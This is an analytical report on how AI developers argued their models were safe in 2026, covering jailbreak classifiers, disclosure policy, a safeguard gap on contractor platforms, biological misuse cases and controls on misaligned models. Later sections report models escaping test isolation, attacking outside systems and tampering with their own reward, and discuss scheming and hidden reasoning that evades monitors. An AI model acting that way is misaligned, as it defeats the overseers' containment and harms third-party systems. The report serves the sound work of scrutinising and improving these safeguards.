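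By late May, Anthropic reported "swift progress" on safeguards and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It gave the Glasswing partners the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

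Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though these tests included no attempts to evade them. Participants in an external bounty did try to evade them and found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An unnamed outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques.

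In a brief initial test, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still released the model. That decision can be defensible, since AISI's progress fell short of a jailbreak, but a reviewer would want to know how far AISI got, how long it had, and what Anthropic changed in response.

Anthropic's account of the delay is credible because it set the condition publicly in April, before it knew when it could meet it. However, it set no measurable test for "reliably". In June it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it would notice them before attackers used them at scale. This goal is more realistic but weaker. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met a standard fixed in April or one that Anthropic settled on as it went along.

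Anthropic also released the model sooner by accepting more false alarms. It sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. The classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have triggered them far more often. Because of the safeguards, the general public also did not get the capabilities that had worried Anthropic in April. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quoted the company as still working on "the general cyber use cases".

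With the new models, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' data. It wanted the records partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Four months earlier, it had played down the analysis of stored conversations for biological misuse, so either cyberattacks made such analysis more valuable or Anthropic had reconsidered.

Google followed a similar sequence in the autumn with Gemini 4 Argon, which it first gave only to vetted defenders. General access through Google's developer interface began on 13 October, two weeks after the announcement, according to *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)* (2026) by Future AGI, a company that sells AI security tools. By then Google had added real-time screening for cyber and biological misuse.

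### What an outside reader can verify

Compared with a standard safety case, Anthropic's biological argument is strongest in how it handles doubts. It lists routes an attacker might take, much as a safety case lists defeaters, and gives a reason for thinking each disclosed route unlikely. It is weakest in its top-level claim, because neither "significant obstacles" nor "very low" sets a limit that the evidence could exceed. It also has no equivalent of Clymer and colleagues' uplift model to connect 50 hours of expert effort to a level of harm. Anthropic would say, probably correctly, that any such number would be poorly grounded, but it could still publish a range or state which findings would change its verdict.

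Outsiders can check some of the evidence by attacking the public models, as AISI and FAR.AI do. They could also test whether different platforms block the same requests. In 2025 Anthropic did not publish its account of safeguards on other companies' platforms. By 2026 it was describing regular tests that send identical prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds. But someone with an ordinary account could not have discovered that the biology filters were off for Anthropic's contractors, and cannot check how the company vets exempted users or how long it takes to fix a jailbreak.

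There is good reason for the redactions, since a full account of the threat models and defences would help attackers, but they also remove some of the information a reviewer most needs. If one of eight routes to harm is blacked out, a reader cannot judge whether the defences cover it or whether it is more worrying than the other seven. Aggregate figures would often be safe to publish. For example, Anthropic could give the median time it takes to fix a jailbreak without describing any.

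A trusted reviewer with access to the unredacted text could check much of the rest. Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio advised on Anthropic's threat models, and outside testers attacked its classifiers. But in 2025 Anthropic decided for itself what its standard required and whether it had met it. This outside help does not replace a review of how the whole argument fits together, which is what the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case objected to most seriously.

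Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's, according to its chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also proposed that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators could inspect fix times, vetting records and redacted sections directly. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their disagreements with the company, and on who chooses and pays them.

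## Evidence gathered after release

Before release, a safety case is largely a forecast of what attackers will do and how well the safeguards will hold. Once the model is in use, the developer sees some real attackers and finds faults in its own systems that nobody thought to test for. The response protocol sets out what the developer does about these findings.

### A response protocol, step by step

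Developers publish little about their protocols. Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections has a section on "rapid response", and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has one on incident response and disclosure. Judging by the incidents companies have described, a full protocol would run roughly as follows.

1. The company learns of a problem. Anthropic runs powerful classifiers over stored conversations, pays bounty hunters, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.
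2. Staff grade the problem by how much help it gives an attacker, on which subjects, and how many people could exploit it.
3. They contain it before a proper fix is ready, for instance by cancelling a stolen access key, sending a whole subject to a weaker model, or withdrawing the model.
4. Engineers patch the flaw, often by retraining a classifier on variations of the attack.
5. Testers attack the patched system with new variations and check that it still answers harmless requests.
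6. Investigators trace the accounts that exploited the flaw, read what those accounts obtained, and ban the ones that misused it.
7. The company warns other developers whose models may share the weakness, tells the authorities if someone may have obtained dangerous help, and eventually informs the public.
8. The authors of the safety case work out which premise the incident contradicts, and send the revised argument back to the governance body.

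Detecting an incident can take far longer than responding to it. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web, and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without biology classifiers blocking requests. The 90 minutes were less than half a percent of those two weeks, so faster containment would have reduced the exposure very little.

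Outside testers help with detection too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded from Anthropic's August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

The type of harm determines how fast the later steps must be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies. In one case, they were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Daily patching is too slow for such attacks, whereas the invented biology example left 25 days to fix a jailbreak.

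How quickly a company acts also depends on how much containment disrupts legitimate users. A company that can route requests about one topic to a weaker model can justify acting on a suspicion, but one that can only withdraw the whole model will want proof first.

The US government, rather than Anthropic, shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its June launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe as "alleged" and narrow. Anthropic later restored the model worldwide. People could disagree about whether a narrow jailbreak justified a quick patch or a total shutdown, and in June there was no agreed scale for settling the question.

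### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic's response included a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its Project Glasswing partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum's system grades the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope, and how easy it is to deploy.

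These are sensible things to measure because each corresponds to part of the risk. The capability gained is close to uplift, scope separates universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, and ease of deployment affects how many attackers could use the method.

Combining the factors into one grade is harder. Suppose each gets a score from 0 to 10. One jailbreak restores nearly all the model's ability (9) across nearly all of biology (9), but takes an expert days to set up (2). Another works on every subject (10) for anyone who can paste a paragraph (10), but garbles the answers so badly that they are useless (0). Both average 6.7, although the second adds no risk. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, since a jailbreak that restores no capability would score zero.

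A jailbreak's grade can also change suddenly. If the expert posts the method with instructions, its ease of deployment might rise from 2 to 9 while everything else stays the same. The response team should therefore regrade a private jailbreak as soon as it becomes public and shorten the deadline for the fix.

A common scale would let outsiders compare how companies handle similar flaws. But the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the scale will be less useful if each company applies it to its own failures without anyone checking.

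### The dispute over reporting

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. They argue that an outsider who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has nowhere safe to report it. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a concrete way to do so. To report weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher must join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even jailbreaks that have already been fixed without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

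Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), by contrast, either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no way to describe a method of attack and no assurance that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic quickly retrained a classifier in 2025, which supports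 their argument, although the company expected deeper flaws to take longer to fix.

Companies have a good reason to want a jailbreak kept secret until they fix it, because attackers could use a published one at once. In conventional cybersecurity, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months and then published it. This suits jailbreaks less well, because a software patch usually fixes a flaw for good, whereas a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model or on the next release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose that prompts and harmful outputs stay confidential. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers without waiting.

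Anthropic already accepts most of these terms for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing, and alert other companies, though Anthropic pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biology programme to government pressure after the shutdown. Anthropic could justify keeping details secret in the biology programme because nobody can take back a weapons recipe once it is public, but that is no reason to stop a researcher from warning another developer.

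Their second objection is that companies grade submissions themselves, by private criteria, and look better if the grades are low. A company may also prefer not to acknowledge a report because the record could later help someone sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house eventually receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once, and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI systems to the center. The clearing house would need very good security because it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks.

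### Eleven months without classifiers

A reporting channel for jailbreaks would not have found one of the largest safeguard failures that any developer has disclosed, because the safeguard was not in place and nobody needed a jailbreak. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to apply its blocking classifiers for biological weapons to its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

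The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off blocking for any traffic that carried it. It also switched off logging, so none of that traffic reached the systems Anthropic used to look for misuse. The company could investigate later only because the raw transcripts still existed.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated weapon makers in its threat model. Such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, a job that involves asking for dangerous material. Most contractors could also hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

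The gap exposed Anthropic to risk from more people than its deliberate exemptions do. The earlier example used an invented risk per person that gave a 10% yearly chance of at least one case among 10,000 exempted users. With 50,000 people at the same risk, the chance would be about 39%. The contractors' risk per person may also have been higher, because Anthropic had not vetted them itself.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the users had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have both beneficial and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged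 it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378 red-teaming ones. If 30 of those chosen at random contain nothing concerning, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 35 of the 378 do. Anthropic had itself identified a red-teaming job as a plausible cover for an attacker, so it should have read all 378, which would have taken a small team a few days. The conversations were short, but that is weak evidence that they were harmless, because a contractor with months of access could have asked for help a little at a time.

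Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It had written the February argument while the gap was open, without considering the feedback platforms as a route to harm. Neither rating has a number attached, so outsiders cannot tell how big the change was. For August, thezvi reports Anthropic's verdict on biological risk as low but not negligible, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic thought the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues" it did not know about. That reasoning is sound, because it had missed this fault for eleven months and could have missed others. thezvi drew a similar conclusion, writing that if someone claimed to have got round the classifiers, there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether and not found a jailbreak.

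Red teaming would not have revealed the gap, because a test of a safeguard covers only the places where the safeguard is running. Suppose that a classifier stops 99% of attacks but 5% of attackers have a route that bypasses it. About 6% of attacks then succeed (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Improving the classifier to stop 99.9% would lower this only to about 5.1%, while closing the route would lower it to 1%. Anthropic had relied most on hours of expert effort, which measure only the classifier's strength.

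Checking coverage takes much less work than building a better classifier. Anthropic could extend the identical-prompt tests it already runs across cloud platforms to every other route to its models. It could also look for routes with no refusals. At the 0.05% refusal rate of its 2026 production system, 133 million harmless exchanges would produce about 66,000 refusals, or about 200 a day. A route with none would stand out within a day or so, provided the company counted the traffic separately from the classifier's own logs, which the flag had switched off.

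According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals could still have similar gaps without knowing it, as Anthropic did for most of a year. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for this one.

### Biological research in Anthropic's traffic

Where logging works, a developer can learn who is trying to misuse its models. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research among the misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. It believed no company had published such evidence before. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. It was worried about research that could contribute to weapons, the involvement of state-linked or military institutions, and efforts to hide.

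| Research | What the classifiers did | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked all the related requests that Anthropic first reviewed | A military research institute was to do the work |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | A US server hid the user's location, and the username was auto-generated |
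| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Logins came through proxies shared with a banned network of accounts |
| An atlas of venom toxins and a system for redesigning them | Let most of it through by design | The work was part of a state-supported programme, and the user evaded regional limits |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Let most of it through by design | The user told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

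The chikungunya case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The subject and the military connection led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that retained no data. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

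Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and the other companies affected. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners that retained no data. Claude also helped edit papers from the chikungunya project, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The ban delayed the operator by a few days, about as long as the four days assumed for opening a new account in the earlier worked example.

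The diverted requests are also relevant to marginal risk. Anthropic's block worked on its own service, but the platform's users could still ask a more permissive model. That would show that blocking achieves little only if the scientists got equally good help from the other model. Whether they did depends on how capable that model was, and Anthropic gives no assessment of this.

The bird flu case is a rare test of an inability argument in real use. In February, Anthropic argued that models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 were too weak to need its stronger safeguards. A scientist with a plan to engineer a dangerous virus then exchanged thousands of messages with those two models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis, study design and writing, well below what a stronger model would have given. This supports the February argument, although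 the judgement is Anthropic's own and the research was at an early stage.

The classifiers had much less effect on the orthopoxvirus application. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole proposal in about an hour, including its central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistical plans. Identifying a gene that helps a virus evade immunity is as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that function as it is to someone who wants to weaken the virus. No classifier can identify the user's intent from a well-written grant application.

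Anthropic had designed these classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The people it caught were trained scientists, several of them with state support, who resemble the well-resourced teams in its threat model for novel weapons. In February, its only mitigation for that threat was to keep monitoring what its models could do. The September cases therefore suggest that the threat Anthropic defends against better is not the one that appears most often in its records. The cases are a poor basis for estimating how common either threat is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and investigated users linked to adversarial states. In one 30-day search for such users, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

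The company also had a commercial reason to look vigilant, since it was planning to offer shares to the public that autumn (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Still, much of what it disclosed was unflattering, including the operator's quick return and the proposal that Opus 5 wrote in an hour.

Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. For everyone else, it wants to filter the most dangerous material and retain enough data to spot patterns across conversations.

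### Loosening Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In the weeks after release, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that the new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in its tests.

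The change mainly helps people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and doctors with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic says it keeps this restriction because Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift.

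Starting with a wide block and then narrowing it was the right order, because a block that is too wide wastes people's time only until the company relaxes it, while dangerous help can't be taken back. But Anthropic didn't publish enough for readers to judge the revision. It gave a figure for the reduction in fallbacks, but for harmful and dual-use research it said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger". That description would still be accurate if the share of harmful requests the classifier missed had doubled from 1% to 2%.

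Blocked requests now go to a weaker model, Opus 5, which drafted the orthopoxvirus proposal. This fallback reduces what a malicious user can get, but the reduction may be modest for a trained scientist.

Anthropic vets researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Similarly, it reserves the version without cyber safeguards for its Glasswing partners. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic also published a detailed list of the cyber harms that the classifiers do and do not target. A security engineer whose request is refused can use the list to work out whether the refusal was a mistake, and has better grounds for a complaint if it was.

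Complaints about refusals help find such mistakes, but a developer should not loosen a classifier because of complaints alone. The operator of the chikungunya platform had Claude write code to send sensitive requests to other models, and described this as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Vetting would also have to go beyond checking that an applicant is a real scientist with a real employer, because the bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution. The reviewer would have to judge the institution and the project too.

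### Misuse that leaves no record

Companies' enforcement figures give little indication of how much misuse the companies miss. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers violations of all the company's policies, including its regional restrictions. A rise in bans could result from more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

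A low count of serious incidents is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the safeguards deterred attackers, that few people tried, or that the company missed the incidents. Suppose that monitoring catches a share *d* of serious attempts, and a company sees none in a year. If attempts occur at random, the company can be 95% confident only that the expected number of attempts that year was below about 3/*d*. That limit is about six if monitoring catches half of attempts and about 60 if it catches one in twenty. On the contractor platforms, *d* was zero until Anthropic went back to the transcripts, so the absence of alerts set no limit on the number of attempts.

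A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. In an invented example, classifiers identify 20 suspicious accounts, an investigation of shared proxies identifies 15, and five accounts are on both lists. The proxy investigation therefore caught a quarter of the accounts that the classifiers found. If it caught a quarter of all such accounts, there are about 60 in total, and the developer has found only 30. This method, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that the two searches are independent. A careful attacker who avoids one will probably avoid the other, so the true number is likely to be higher. Neither search works on conversations that the developer has agreed not to keep, and the chikungunya platform's users switched to such conversations after the bans.

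## Plans for internal use and misaligned models

Developers also build safeguards against a model's own misconduct, test them and argue that they suffice, but their evidence is weaker. A red team tries to break a classifier, so its failure is some evidence that the classifier works. A model's good behavior in a test is less informative, because a misaligned model may have reason to behave well until the test is over. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), an early proposal for dealing with this problem, defines scheming as an AI system hiding its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

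### Google DeepMind's process for misalignment

Google DeepMind runs a separate process for misalignment, which begins at a TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to find and use details of where it is running. A model reaches the TCL if it has enough of both that, without further mitigations, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The weapons thresholds are different because they require that the model actually provides uplift, not just that the company cannot rule it out.

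AI research has two CCLs above the TCL. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The first is an odd trigger for a plan. By the time a model reaches it, staff have already been using the model for the work that the plan is meant to make safe, so any warning has to come from the alert threshold.

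Google DeepMind lists four safeguards as possibilities, alongside its measures against large-scale misuse:

- limiting affordances, which means restricting the tools, files and networks that the model can reach;
- monitoring what it does and escalating anything suspicious;
- auditing;
- alignment training, which is meant to make the model want to behave well.

The first three can still work if the fourth has failed. The assessment then follows the misuse process, except that the tests must also cover whether the model itself could get past the safeguards. At the TCL, the company may also take a shortcut and accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that would make it dangerous. That is the hardest claim in the framework to support, because tests show what a model did, which is only indirect evidence of what it tends to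 do.

The governance function also reviews high-risk internal deployments. The misuse process leaves these out because Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders. That is reasonable for employees, but background checks don't protect against a misaligned model.

The process has two gaps. Google DeepMind does not require the review for "further development", which includes training. The only full capability assessment with a fixed deadline is the one due before a model's first external release. The company says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate", but staff could start using a model for sensitive work before anyone had established that it had reached a threshold.

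### Incidents during tests

An incident in July 2026 showed why those gaps matter. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that the evaluation could measure their full cyber abilities. 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. A plan that starts with a proposed release would therefore not have covered it.

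OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, in which the model was intentionally given internet access. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards in all these cases.

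Capability evaluations call for running the model without safeguards, so the first step of the loop uses the unprotected model, often thousands of times, on tasks that reward persistence in getting round obstacles. The assurance evaluations of the public version provide little evidence about this use, since they test safeguards that are switched off during it. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they actually use their models.

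Such behaviour can also be too rare for an ordinary test to catch. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and the office of US Representative Casar asked whether it could affirm that there were no others. If each incident was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A test of 1,000 similar runs would have had a 2% chance of showing at least one such incident, and a 95% chance would have required about 141,000 runs.

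Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a classifier that looks for escape attempts. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners now have to keep test environments off the internet by default, verify this before each evaluation, and monitor runs live. Anthropic also asks them to check that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it.

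One of its rules is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the second sentence is false, and a model that notices may start to doubt whether anything else it sees is real.

Better containment does not explain why the models behaved this way. Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Some tasks have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them from its real collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

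The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce dangerous behavior. It can't show how much such tasks contributed to the July incidents, since no real training run would consist only of tasks like these. But it suggests that a plan for handling misaligned models should include checks on the training tasks. When Anthropic froze changes to its tasks for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for cheating, faults or misconfiguration. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

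### OpenAI's rules for training and internal use

OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 28 September it published guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before such a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, of the quality found in aviation or nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star".

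The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, as reported by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The review would work as follows.

1. The training team writes the safety argument.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the result, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
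4. During the run, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company is ready to pause every affected run.

The dissent report sensibly addresses the worry that people who write safety cases want approval, though the dissenter still works for the company. The vetoes settle who can stop a run, which Google DeepMind's framework leaves open. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also wants to hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety argument in their performance reviews, and to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Tracing matters because a misaligned model may have generated training data for its successors or graded their answers, and withdrawing the model would not undo that.

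In November OpenAI described its safeguards from training to release. During training it relies on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff use a model in their ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Containment is then much less effective, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before each move to a wider stage. These reviews are very important because each wider stage depends more on the model's alignment, for which the evidence is weakest.

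On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration fault to make a limited connection to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

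OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the work. A rule that pauses work when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped either, because someone responded almost at once. Another rule OpenAI described in November would have helped, because it stops the work automatically as soon as monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

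The table separates the practices that OpenAI described as current in November from the recommendations it was still introducing in September.

| Stage | Described as current practice | Recommended, with introduction under way |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Isolation from the internet | Safety argument, dissent report and individual vetoes |
| During training | Monitoring of all frontier models' output, with an automatic stop if one reaches the internet | Automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert |
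| Before wider internal use | Safety review, with tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model | |
| After a failure | Investigation, with disclosure where possible and appropriate | Public findings and prompt notice to affected outsiders |

Even the practices in the middle column are mostly OpenAI's own rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls the alignment check before the Astra model's wider internal use "mandatory", but OpenAI itself imposes that requirement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its Californian and European duties, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Regulators may therefore have little power over other internal deployment.

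### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic has published a fuller argument about misalignment than either of the others. Its August 2026 report covers the models it had by 15 July, including one it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally. The Next Web reported that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

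Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown severe kinds that would appear across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown severe kinds that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind, the risk is

probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

and the total is the sum of the three. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, went through the supporting claims one at a time. In outline they are:

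1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are bad at reasoning or acting without leaving visible signs.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from the unknown context-dependent kind is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
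6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The list of threats considered is sufficient.

These claims alone would give a rating of "very low". Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

Anthropic acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on claim 1, because many of the other claims also fail if the models do have strong covert capabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1% chance that severe misalignment has gone unnoticed and a 5% chance that safeguards would then fail, so the chance of both is 0.05%. If it is false, the two chances are 30% and 60%, so the chance of both is 18%. The overall chance is about 1.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where claim 1 is false. A reviewer who averaged each chance separately and then multiplied the averages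 would get about 0.4%, less than a quarter of the right answer.

thezvi agrees that claim 1 is probably true for now, but has doubts about the evidence, most of which comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities. Anthropic concedes in the report that it may be wrong about claim 1. It has also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model trained that way may learn to conceal what it is really thinking, and monitors rely on reading that reasoning.

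Another objection is to the list of threats Anthropic considers. Its eight routes to catastrophe, which include sabotaged safety research, hidden flaws planted in code, and a model copying itself out of the company, all involve intended harm. thezvi points out that the harm in OpenAI's incident was mostly a side effect of the models pursuing a task, and doubts that ruling out eight routes Anthropic had prepared for is much evidence about the ones it had not thought of. The report excludes honest mistakes by definition. But two weeks later, Anthropic named recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, as one of the two alignment failures behind its own incidents, which largely supports thezvi's objection.

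thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it had found the intrusions during testing only by searching old records. Anthropic has since admitted that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. On claim 6, thezvi argues that misalignment which is everywhere and still undetected has, almost by definition, got past the safeguards that would have to contain it. Anthropic's defence is that it claims only "somewhat likely" and leans on claim 1, which returns the argument to its weakest point.

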